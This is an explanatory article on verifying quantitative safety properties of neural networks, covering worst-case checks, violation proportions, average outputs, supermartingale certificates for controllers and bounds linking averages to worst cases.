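# Why integrals of neural network outputs over input regions matter for verifying quantitative safety properties

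## What it means to integrate a network's output over a region

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably over a whole set of inputs, which testing one input at a time cannot do. Most work in the field concerns yes-or-no requirements that the output stay within some bound for every input in the set. A smaller body of work measures the share of inputs whose outputs break the bound, or the average output. Both are integrals over the input set, either of the network's output or of something computed from it.

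### Worst case, average output and violation proportion

A trained network is a function that uses fixed weights to turn input numbers into output numbers. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that verification researchers use as a standard test case, the inputs describe the positions, orientations and velocities of two aircraft, and the output picks one of five steering decisions, such as "hard left" or "soft left". An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives one score per class. When a network has several outputs, researchers usually combine them into one number that grows as the behaviour gets worse. For a classifier, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the right class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes, so a positive result means a misclassification. Let f(x)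 be this measure of bad behaviour for an input x.

To ask a safety question about f, one has to settle on a region, a distribution and a limit. The input region is the set of inputs under study: a box of sensor readings, say, or all images within a small distance of one photograph. The input distribution p gives the likelihood of each input in the region. The uniform distribution weights equal volumes equally, and Webb and colleagues note that other choices can reflect that some violations do more damage than others. A violation is an input at which f(x) exceeds a limit c. Three numbers then describe the network:

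- the worst case, max f(x), over all x in the region;
- the average output, ∫ f(x) p(x) dx;
- the violation proportion, ∫ 1[f(x) > c] p(x) dx.

The function 1[f(x) > c] equals 1 at inputs where the inequality holds and 0 everywhere else, so integrating it against p gives the total probability of the violating inputs. The violation proportion is therefore also an average, taken after converting each output to 0 for pass or 1 for fail. Webb and colleagues proposed it as a measure of robustness. Some later work reports the complement. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), "probabilistic robustness" is one minus the integral.

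The average output is taken over inputs, for a single network with fixed weights, because a safety check concerns the particular network to be deployed. Much of deep learning theory instead averages over random choices of the weights, which is a different calculation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The same formula also covers an average loss or cost, because a loss or cost computed from the output works like one more layer on the end of the network.

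For language models, the integral becomes a sum because text inputs are discrete. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw each token of the input (a word or a fragment of one) independently from specified probabilities, which gives every string x a probability p(x). They ask how likely the model is to produce a particular next token t. The answer is Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] over all strings x, where M(x) is the token that the model ranks highest. This sum is finite but has too many terms to write out, because their models' vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ strings of ten tokens.

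### ReLU networks and linear pieces

Much of the exact work on these integrals concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. For a given input, every neuron is either active (positive output) or inactive (zero output). Inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive neurons share one formula for the network's output, a·x + b, because each ReLU in a fixed pattern either always passes its input through or always outputs 0.

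Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a small network with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons in two layers. The first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). When y > x > 0, the first layer gives x, y and 0, the second gives y − x, y and 0, and the output is (y − x) − y + 0 = −x. Elsewhere in the plane the output is 0 or −y. The network therefore has three output formulas, but its six neurons have seven different on/off patterns, and it has between three and seven linear regions, depending on which of the six common definitions is used.

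A linear piece is a part of the input region on which the network is a single linear function, possibly with a constant term. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, though the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The exact number rarely matters for integration. The integral over each piece is elementary, and adding these integrals gives the exact total. *Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (Baharlouei, Brevis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to integrate networks with one hidden layer over two-dimensional domains.

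### A worked example

For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(10x − 9) has two linear pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Its output is 0 up to x = 0.9, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. Inputs are uniformly distributed over the interval, and the limit is c = 0.8.

The worst case is 1, at x = 1. The average output is the area under the graph, a triangle with base 0.1 and height 1, so it equals 0.05. The output exceeds the limit when 10x − 9 > 0.8, which means x > 0.98. This interval has length 0.02, so the network violates the limit on 2% of the region.

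Now compare a network that ignores its input and always gives 0.05. Its average is the same, and it has no violations at all. Two further networks complete the picture:

| Network on the interval from 0 to 1 | Worst case | Average output | Violation proportion (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(10x − 9) | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |
| constant 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| ReLU(40x − 38.4) | 1.6 | 0.032 | 2% |

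Any one of the three numbers can stay the same while the other two change. The last row is perhaps the least intuitive, because its worst case is higher than that of ReLU(10x − 9), but its average is lower and its violation proportion is the same.

The two integrals also depend on the input distribution, while the worst case over a fixed region does not. Suppose inputs near 1 are likelier than inputs near 0, with density p(x) = 2x. For ReLU(10x − 9), the violation proportion nearly doubles, to 3.96%, and the average rises to about 0.097, but the worst case is still 1. A violation proportion therefore means little without the input distribution.

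A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot compute the 0/1 function 1[f(x) > c] exactly when the output f(x) crosses the limit c within the region. It can approximate this function with ReLU(k(f(x) − c)) − ReLU(k(f(x) − c) − 1), which is 0 up to the limit, rises steeply, and equals 1 once f(x) reaches c + 1/k. With k = 100, the average of this expression over the example region is 1.95%, compared with a true violation proportion of 2%. A method that computes average outputs can therefore also approximate violation proportions, though this adds two neurons and some very steep slopes to the network.

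### Pointwise and quantitative properties

Neural network verification usually checks the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the requirement as a condition ψ that f(x) must satisfy for all x in the region. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the condition fails. Finding one refutes the requirement, and proving that none exists establishes it. The most widely studied case is local robustness, which requires the network to give every input within distance ε of a correctly classified image x₀ the same class as x₀.

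VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses questions of this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an instance as a network, a condition on its inputs paired with a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The score does not depend on how much of the region fails. With a limit of 0.8, the example network is judged to violate the property as soon as a tool produces x = 0.99, where the output is 0.9, and it would get the same verdict if it exceeded the limit on half the interval.

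Yes-or-no verdicts are also touchy at the boundary. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the stated constraints only within a small numerical tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues explain that this could turn a requirement that holds into one that fails. The example network shows how. With the limit at c = 1 it has no violations, because its output reaches 1 and never exceeds it. Loosen the test to count anything above 0.9999 and the verdict flips, while the violation proportion moves only from 0 to 0.001%. (A network that runs flat just below the limit would not be so forgiving.)

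To put a requirement on the proportion itself, researchers use the idea of a preimage: the set of inputs that the network maps into a chosen set of outputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, gave a definition of a quantitative property that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, kept. It consists of an input region I, an output set O and a required proportion q between 0 and 1. (Both papers write p for the proportion; q avoids a clash with the density p(x).) The network satisfies the property when

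vol({x in I : f(x) in O}) / vol(I) ≥ q.

One example is a small network that takes a position on a 2 × 2 grid and assigns it to one of four parking lots. Let I be the square that the first lot occupies, let O be the set of outputs that score the first lot highest, and let q = 0.9. The network satisfies the property if it assigns at least 90% of the square's area to the first lot. A simpler example is ReLU(10x − 9) for x between 0 and 1, with O containing all outputs up to 0.8. The preimage of O runs from 0 to 0.98, which is 98% of the input range, so the property holds at q = 0.95 and fails at q = 0.99.

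This definition compares volumes, so it assumes a uniform distribution, and the ratio on the left is one minus the violation proportion. It does not cover average outputs.

A network that meets the requirement at every input also satisfies the quantitative property with q = 1. The converse can fail, because a violation at an isolated point has zero volume and doesn't change the ratio. If O contains only outputs strictly below 1, the example network breaks the requirement only at x = 1, and the ratio is still exactly 1. Webb and colleagues treat a violation probability of exactly zero as equivalent to classical verification, which is correct except when violations exist but have total probability zero. When a violation means f(x) > c, this exception cannot occur for a continuous network on a box with the uniform distribution. If the output is above c at one input, it is also above c at all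 inputs close enough to it, and those inputs have positive volume, though it may be extremely small.

### Monte Carlo sampling

The default way to compute either integral is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N inputs at random from p, runs the network on each, and averages the results. The results are the outputs themselves for the average output, and zeros and ones for the violation proportion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of the error, as σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For a proportion v this becomes √(v(1 − v)/N). On the example network, 10,000 draws estimate the violation proportion of 2% with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, and the average output of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.0018. Convergence is slow, since each further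 decimal place requires a hundred times as many draws. But the formula does not depend on the number of input dimensions, whereas the work of ordinary numerical integration typically grows exponentially with it, so sampling is the natural choice for images. Sampling works less well for small proportions, where the important measure is the error relative to v, roughly 1/√(Nv). If one input in a million is a violation, 10,000 draws will contain none about 99% of the time, and the estimate will be 0, just as for a network with no violations. Wu and Hilton similarly note that, for language models, the sample average cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A sample with no violations still supports a confidence bound, an upper limit on v that is wrong with at most a stated probability. For the worst case, the largest output among the draws is only a lower limit.

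## Which safety questions need a proportion or an average, and which need a check of every input

The usual argument for measuring integrals is that a yes-or-no verifier returns the same result for a network that fails on 0.001% of a region as for one that fails on 90%. This argument is most convincing when the requirement itself concerns a proportion or an average, and much less so when someone is deliberately looking for the worst input.

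### Comparing networks that all fail

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues gave two reasons for counting violations. Training is a random process that leaves some errors behind, so finding one bad input is no surprise. Designers also tend to claim that a system behaves well with high probability, which a single counterexample does not refute. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) says that conventional software verification covers all input data, whereas for neural networks "the existence of a few counterexamples seems acceptable". This statement describes an attitude more than it justifies one, since whether a few counterexamples are acceptable depends on their consequences.

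Baluta and colleagues applied this idea to four small binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, that read handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels. For each of 30 test images, their tool estimated how many ways of flipping a few pixels would change the network's answer. There are 5,051 ways to flip at most two of the 100 pixels, and about 75 million ways to flip exactly five.

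| Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Answer changes, up to 2 flips | Answer changes, exactly 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% |

A yes-or-no check on the same images would report only how many of them had at least one bad flip. The counts are more informative, but they are incomplete and imprecise. The most accurate network looks worst at five flips, at 38.7%, but 17 of its 30 counts ran out of time, so that figure is based on at most 13 images. The tool also guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence, so the gap between 10.3% and 11.1% is too small to show which is higher. Baluta and colleagues concluded that the one-layer network had the fewest bad inputs at every number of flips, but their figures support this only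 at five flips.

They also counted violations after two kinds of adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data to make a network more robust. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the trained network had more bad inputs within two flips than the original. For the one-layer network, the average count rose from 561 to 942 after one round of one method. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample would probably have missed these increases.

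Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, made a similar case for ordinary networks, whose weights are not limited to two values. They wanted to count violations to choose the safest of several models, steer training towards fewer violations, and estimate how often a deployed system would err. A full list of violations would also let engineers block those inputs at run time or add them to the training data. Their worked example is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the requirement fails, but this one input doesn't show how common violations are. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points violate the requirement, or 87.7%. Marzari and colleagues proved that getting such a count exactly is far harder than finding one violation.

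### Demographic parity

Some safety requirements cannot be stated as a condition on each input. For others, counting violations is useful for ranking networks that fail, but the real requirement is arguably zero violations, and the count only measures progress towards it.

Take a network that decides whether to hire people or give them credit. Demographic parity is a fairness requirement that compares approval rates between groups. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write it as

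P[net(x) = yes | x is disadvantaged] / P[net(x) = yes | x is advantaged] ≥ γ,

where x is a random person from the population and γ is commonly 0.8. Each conditional probability is itself a quotient, so the test combines four integrals over the population: the share of people who are disadvantaged and approved (p₁), the share who are disadvantaged (p₂), the share who are advantaged and approved (p₃), and the share who are advantaged (p₄). The requirement becomes p₁p₄ / (p₂p₃) ≥ 0.8. If 40% of the population is disadvantaged, and the network approves 12% of the population from that group and 24% from the other, then the approval rates are 30% and 40%. The ratio is 0.75, and the network fails.

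No single applicant's decision can show that a network violates demographic parity, and a small example proves that no list of allowed decisions for each applicant could replace it. Suppose there are four equally likely applicants, A1 and A2 from the advantaged group and D1 and D2 from the disadvantaged one. A network that approves only A1 and D1 has an approval-rate ratio of 1, and so does a network that approves only A2 and D2. A pointwise requirement that accepts both networks must allow every decision either one makes. Since each applicant is approved by one network and rejected by the other, the requirement would also accept a network that approves A1 and A2 and rejects D1 and D2, which has a ratio of 0.

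A verifier can check dependency fairness case by case, since it requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or race. Boetius and colleagues reject it as a substitute for demographic parity because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the attribute from the network. Approval rates may still differ widely if the network uses job history and job history differs between the groups. Whether demographic parity is the right definition of fairness remains in dispute, but anyone who adopts it has to work with proportions.

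### Risk limits and exposure

Regulators also state risk limits as rates. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, a figure drawn from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. (In 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation, including its definition of automated valet parking.)

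Aviation has worked this way for decades. The older European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* starts from a target of at most one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours, again 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers cannot tell whether an aircraft meets this target until they have analysed all its systems together. The text therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that about 100 failure conditions could prevent a safe landing, and divides the risk equally among them, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, still uses an average probability per flight hour in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

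A rate becomes a number of incidents once one multiplies it by exposure. A system that fails once in ten million uses sounds reliable. With a billion uses a day it fails

10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100

times a day on average, or 36,500 times a year. With a million uses a day, the same system fails about once every ten days. The multiplication is valid even when the uses are not independent, because expected values add up regardless. Dependence affects the timing. If copies of a network share a weakness that some rare event triggers, the same long-run average could arrive as 3,000 failures on one day of each month and none on the others.

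The violation proportion of a network is one of several factors in this calculation. Suppose a driving network runs ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If every violation killed someone, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require a violation proportion below about 3 × 10⁻¹². Most violations presumably do much less harm, since the next run may correct the mistake or another system may brake. If one violation in a million were fatal, the violation proportion would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A verdict of "violated" doesn't give the proportion that this calculation needs. A proof that no violation exists gives a proportion of zero, but only for the region it covers.

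### Control proofs that contain an average

The examples so far average zeros and ones. Proofs about controllers often need the average of a real-valued output, because random noise affects the systems being controlled. At each step, the system moves from state x to f(x, π(x), ω), where π(x) is the action the control network outputs and ω is a random disturbance.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove that such a system settles into a target region by training another network V, the certificate. It assigns a number of at least 0 to each state, and one can think of this as a distance still to go. For some fixed ε > 0 and every state x outside the target region, V has to satisfy

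E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where E denotes the average over the noise ω. Mathematicians call such a function a ranking supermartingale. It guarantees that the system reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average from a starting state x₀. The reason is that V loses at least ε per step on average and cannot fall below 0.

A toy system shows why the condition uses an average. Let the next state be x/2 + ω, with ω uniform between −1 and 1, and let the target be the interval from −1 to 1. The certificate is V(x) = |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). From x = 1.2, the worst noise moves the state to 1.6, so V doesn't decrease for every ω. But the average of V after the step is 0.68. V decreases by at least 0.375 on average from every state outside the target, so a system that starts at x = 4 takes an average of at most 4/0.375, or about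 11, steps to reach the target.

With a real certificate network, nobody has a formula for the average. Sampling will not do either, as Lechner and colleagues point out, because it gives only statistical bounds and the proof needs certainty. They divide the noise range into cells and use interval arithmetic, which passes whole ranges of numbers through the network, to find an upper limit on V in each cell. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, write the resulting bound as

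E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ Σ P(ω in C) · max V over C,

with the sum running over all cells C. In the toy system at x = 1.2, a single cell gives a bound of 1.6, which is useless. Two equal cells have maxima of 0.6 and 1.6 and give 1.1, already below 1.2. Four cells give 0.925. Finer cells bring the bound closer to the true 0.68, at the price of more computation.

This handles one state, but the proof must cover all of them. Lechner and colleagues check a grid of states and require an extra margin at each point, large enough to cover the states in between. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each function can change. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and both of their test systems had only two variables. So a supermartingale proof needs both an average over the noise and a worst case over the states.

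*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to systems that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Its certificate is a non-negative function V that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and that falls on average until the system reaches the target. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most 1/λ of reaching λ times its starting value. For p = 0.99, V would have to grow at least a hundredfold before the system became unsafe, which has a probability of at most 1%. The paper reports verified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles.

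A guarantee that permits nearly one failure in ten runs is a long way from aviation's limits. Badings and colleagues got much closer, with verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. At that level the original certificate has to climb from 1 to a million between starting states and unsafe ones, and such a steep function needs an extremely fine grid. They used its logarithm, which climbs only from 0 to about 13.8, and also tightened the estimates of the Lipschitz constants. The guarantee still allows one failure per million runs, or up to 1,000 a day for a system that performs a billion runs daily. (The true rate may be far lower, since this is only an upper limit.)

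Reinforcement learning trains a controller by reward, and many of its methods estimate a value function, the average total reward that the controller will collect from a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a suitable reward this function already contains a certificate. If the task is to reach a region that the system then never leaves, the reward is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and the certificate is 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function. The theorem applies only to controllers that succeed with probability 1, and it requires a limit on the expected time to reach the region. It covers continuous systems, but the experiments used a small grid world where Abate and colleagues could compute the value function exactly. Whether approximate value functions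 from ordinary training would pass the check is still open.

### Attackers

The clearest objection to proportions comes from security, where an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from p. One violating input among 10¹⁵ is enough if the attacker can find it, and methods that follow the network's gradients can find inputs that random search would almost never hit. The violation proportion is a fair guide to an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker guesses at random. With a proportion of 10⁻⁷, ten million random guesses have a 63% chance of finding at least one violation. The same proportion offers hardly any assurance against a guided search, whereas a proof that the region contains no violation rules out every attack within it.

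A proof that every input is safe is often impossible because violations exist. For the digit networks of Baluta and colleagues, more than one in ten of the small changes altered the answer on average. A developer of such a network already knows that a check of every input will fail, and needs a way to tell whether a defence is helping.

The success of some attacks is also measured as a proportion. In a trojan attack, an attacker tampers with training so that a particular pattern in the input makes the network give a chosen answer. The attacker wants this to work on as many inputs with the pattern as possible. Baluta and colleagues found that the success rate on a test set could differ considerably from the rate over all inputs with the pattern. Still, a small proportion of failing inputs does not protect a finished system that accepts inputs from hostile people.

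### The choice of distribution

A proportion also depends on the chosen input distribution. Baluta and colleagues weighted all pixel changes equally, so random speckle counted as much as a smudge that a real pen might leave. Marzari and colleagues suggest reading their violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if inputs are uniformly distributed. Real aircraft and road users do not appear uniformly at random. A developer could also improve the reported proportion by choosing a distribution that gives little weight to difficult inputs.

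Pointwise checks also involve a choice, because someone has to draw the boundary of the region, and moving it can change the verdict. But once the boundary is fixed, the result holds for every distribution over the region. For a proportion, the error from assuming the wrong distribution is bounded only under an extra assumption. If the true density is nowhere more than R times the assumed density, the true violation proportion is at most R times the calculated one. In the earlier example, changing the density from uniform to 2x gives R = 2, so the proportion of 2% could at most have doubled to 4%, and it rose to 3.96%.

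This works for one input but quickly becomes useless as the number of inputs grows. With 20 independent inputs, each with a density of up to twice the uniform one, R is 2²⁰, or about a million. With 100 inputs, it is about 10³⁰. If real inputs fall where the assumed distribution has no weight, R has no upper limit.

Sometimes nobody can justify a probability distribution over the inputs. The FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations can arise from too many factors to determine their probabilities. It asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. This seems a sensible precedent for networks whose input distribution nobody can estimate.

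Even a well-chosen distribution can go out of date. Supermartingale certificates rely on two assumptions that can go out of date, a noise distribution and a model of how the system moves. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves 0.01 toward its target on three quarters of its steps and slips back 0.01 on the rest. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which makes the distance a valid certificate. The chance of slipping might rise to one half at the steepest point of a slope that the designers left out of the model. The robot makes no progress there on average, so the certificate is no longer valid.

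Their remedy is to test the certificate while the system runs. A single step is weak evidence, because V may rise by chance, so the monitor accumulates evidence by a kind of betting. It starts with one unit of wealth and, at each step, bets part of it that V will do worse than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase this wealth on average. The inequality behind the reach-avoid guarantee then limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

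Detection is less dependable. Across 18 altered settings of three control systems, the best version of the monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs. In a heating system that lost 8% more heat, it raised an alarm in all 50 runs, but with a median delay of 3,043 observations. In a water-tank system with mild disturbances, it raised an alarm in none of 50. For neural-network certificates taken from Badings and colleagues, it raised alarms in 43.1% of runs when testing whether V still did not rise on average. A monitor of this kind suits slow drift, but would help little where a single bad step causes the accident.

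A proof that covers every input in a region can also become insufficient when conditions change, because it doesn't cover inputs outside that region. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers that depart from its standard scenario parameters should support the assumptions behind their safety measures with monitoring data from vehicles in service. It would be good practice to support the choice of an input region or distribution in the same way.

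### Concentrated and catastrophic failures

An average can also hide rare, severe failures. If the output measures harm, an average of 1 could mean a harm of 1 on every use or a harm of a million once in a million uses. A common approach to safe reinforcement learning limits the expected cost of a run. Žikelić and colleagues consider it less suitable for safety-critical systems because the limit holds only in expectation. Their own method also uses expectations, but to prove a limit on the probability of ever entering the unsafe region.

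A Proportion also doesn't show how violations are distributed among groups. A violation proportion of 0.1% could mean that everyone faces a small risk, or that the system always fails for one user in a thousand. Setting a separate limit for each group or part of the region addresses this. The reach-avoid guarantee goes further by limiting the failure probability to at most 1 − p from every starting state. To account for differences in severity, one can weight each violation by the harm it does or, as the FAA's guidance does, allow severe failures less often than mild ones.

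Neither remedy helps when a failure is so bad that people wouldn't accept it even at the lowest probability they could realistically verify. For such failures, existing standards use rules that don't set a probability. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) said that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless they could show that the combination was extremely improbable. The 2024 guidance replaced this text but kept the rule against single failures.

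The EU regulation combines rules in the same way. Alongside its indicative fatality rate, it requires an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. This is a pointwise property over these speed ranges, so a low accident rate does not make up for a violation. Outside these ranges, the regulation lets the vehicle reduce the severity of a collision instead of avoiding it, if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

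| Safety question | What to compute | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker who controls the input cause a violation? | Check of every input | The region the attacker can reach |
| Which of two failing networks fails less often? | Violation proportion | The input distribution |
| Does a hiring network satisfy demographic parity? | Ratio of two approval rates | The population |
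| Will a fleet stay within a fatality limit per hour? | Violation proportion × runs per hour × deaths per violation | The input distribution and the harm estimate |
| Will a controller reach its target despite noise? | Average certificate output, checked at every state | The noise distribution and the system model |
| Is a failure unacceptable however rare it is? | Check of every input | The boundary of the region |

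## What theorems say about passing between an average and the worst case

A requirement often concerns a different number from the one a developer can compute. For example, random sampling estimates averages, but whether an attacker can succeed depends on the worst case. A few theorems convert one kind of number into another, but most need an extra assumption about the network or the noise, and some give bounds that are too loose to use.

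### From an average to a violation proportion

Markov's inequality turns an average output into an upper limit on the violation proportion, provided that the output is never negative. Suppose the output exceeds c on a share v of the region. Those inputs contribute at least c·v to the average A, and no other input can take anything away. So A ≥ c·v, and therefore

v ≤ A/c.

The example network ReLU(10x − 9) has an average of 0.05, so with a limit of 0.8 its violation proportion is at most 0.05/0.8 = 6.25%. The true figure is 2%. No tighter bound follows from the average alone, because a network whose output is just above 0.8 on nearly 6.25% of the interval and drops steeply to 0 elsewhere has the same average.

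Knowing the average of some power of the output can tighten the upper limit on v, because the same argument gives v ≤ E[f^q]/c^q. For the example network, the average cube of the output is 0.025, so with c = 0.8, v is at most 0.025/0.8³, or 4.9%. A lower limit on v requires a known maximum output M. The average A is then at most c(1 − v) + Mv, so v ≥ (A − c)/(M − c). This bound is informative only when A exceeds c.

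None of this limits the worst case on a continuous region, since a spike can be arbitrarily tall if it is narrow enough. With a finite set of N equally likely inputs, however, a single violation adds 1/N to the violation proportion, so a proved bound below 1/N shows that there are none. For the digit networks of Baluta and colleagues, with at most two flipped pixels, N is 5,051, so the bound must be below about 0.02%. For the ten-token strings of Wu and Hilton, if all were equally likely, it would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷.

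### How much room a violation needs

To rule out narrow spikes one has to limit the slope. Suppose the output changes by at most L when no coordinate of the input moves by more than one unit (mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant). The region is a cube with d inputs between 0 and 1, uniformly distributed, and at some input x* the output exceeds the limit by m. Moving every coordinate by less than m/L lowers the output by less than m, so all inputs that close to x* are violations too. The least favourable place for x* is a corner of the cube, where these inputs fill a smaller cube with sides of m/L. Hence, for m no larger than L,

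v ≥ (m/L)^d.

The example network meets this bound exactly. It has L = 10 and exceeds its limit by m = 0.2 at the endpoint x = 1, so the bound is 0.2/10 = 2%, which is the true violation proportion. Rearranging the bound shows that if the violation proportion is v, the network exceeds its limit by at most L·v^(1/d).

| Number of inputs d | Smallest share that an excess of 0.2 can occupy (L = 10) | Largest excess compatible with a proportion of 10⁻⁶ |
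|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.1 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁵% | 2.5 |

With ten inputs, the smallest share is 10⁻¹⁷ as a fraction, so random draws would almost never land in it. The last column is no more encouraging, because the slope limit alone keeps the excess below 10 as long as the network meets its limit somewhere in the cube. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, learning that only one input in a million is a violation lowers that bound from 10 to 9.96.

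A similar bound applies to an average output. If the output is never negative and reaches M somewhere, the slope limit L restricts how fast it can fall from M, so the average is at least M(M/L)^d/(d + 1). The example network again meets the bound exactly, with an average of 1 × 0.1/2 = 0.05. With ten inputs and the same slope limit, an average of 0.05 is compatible with a worst case of about 7.7.

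*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies the argument to pairs of models. A language model writes a program that simulates an environment, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. If the program and the true environment both have Lipschitz constant L and differ by η at one point, they differ by more than ε throughout a ball of radius (η − ε)/(2L). The 2 in the denominator appears because both functions can change, each at a rate of up to L. The theorem also covers points on the boundary, and the paper shows that the worst case is a corner, where the ball loses a factor of 2 in volume per coordinate.

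His experiments cover the case where no finite L exists. When a cart hits a wall, its velocity jumps to zero, and a program that leaves out the wall can be exactly right everywhere else. Between 0.24% and 31.7% of random runs touched the wall, depending on its position. But in every episode, a planner using the program without the wall drove the cart into the wall, where it stayed. This happened without an attacker, because the planner maximized predicted reward, which was highest on the far side of the wall.

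A useful inequality still exists for such cases, but it uses a different distribution. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Aguilar Martín bounds the planner's loss by the probability that the planner queries the program somewhere the program is wrong. That probability depends on the planner's own queries, so it can be close to 1 even when only a tiny share of random runs touch the wall.

Proving a value of L is also hard for a large network, since finding the steepest slope is itself a worst-case problem.

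### Errors in noise and errors nearby

High dimension makes the cube argument useless, but it strengthens a theorem that runs the other way, from a small proportion of errors to the presence of errors close to most inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take an image that a network classifies correctly and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half. Then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of

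−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean kind. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1% the distance is 0.23.

The result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states in its usual form. If a set has probability Φ(a) under a standard Gaussian distribution, then the points within distance η of that set have probability at least Φ(a + η). This bound is exact for a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no set of the same probability grows more slowly. If the set is the network's errors, then a = Φ⁻¹(μ), and choosing η = −a gives the enlarged set a probability of at least Φ(0), which is one half. Multiplying η by σ converts the distance to the scale of the noise.

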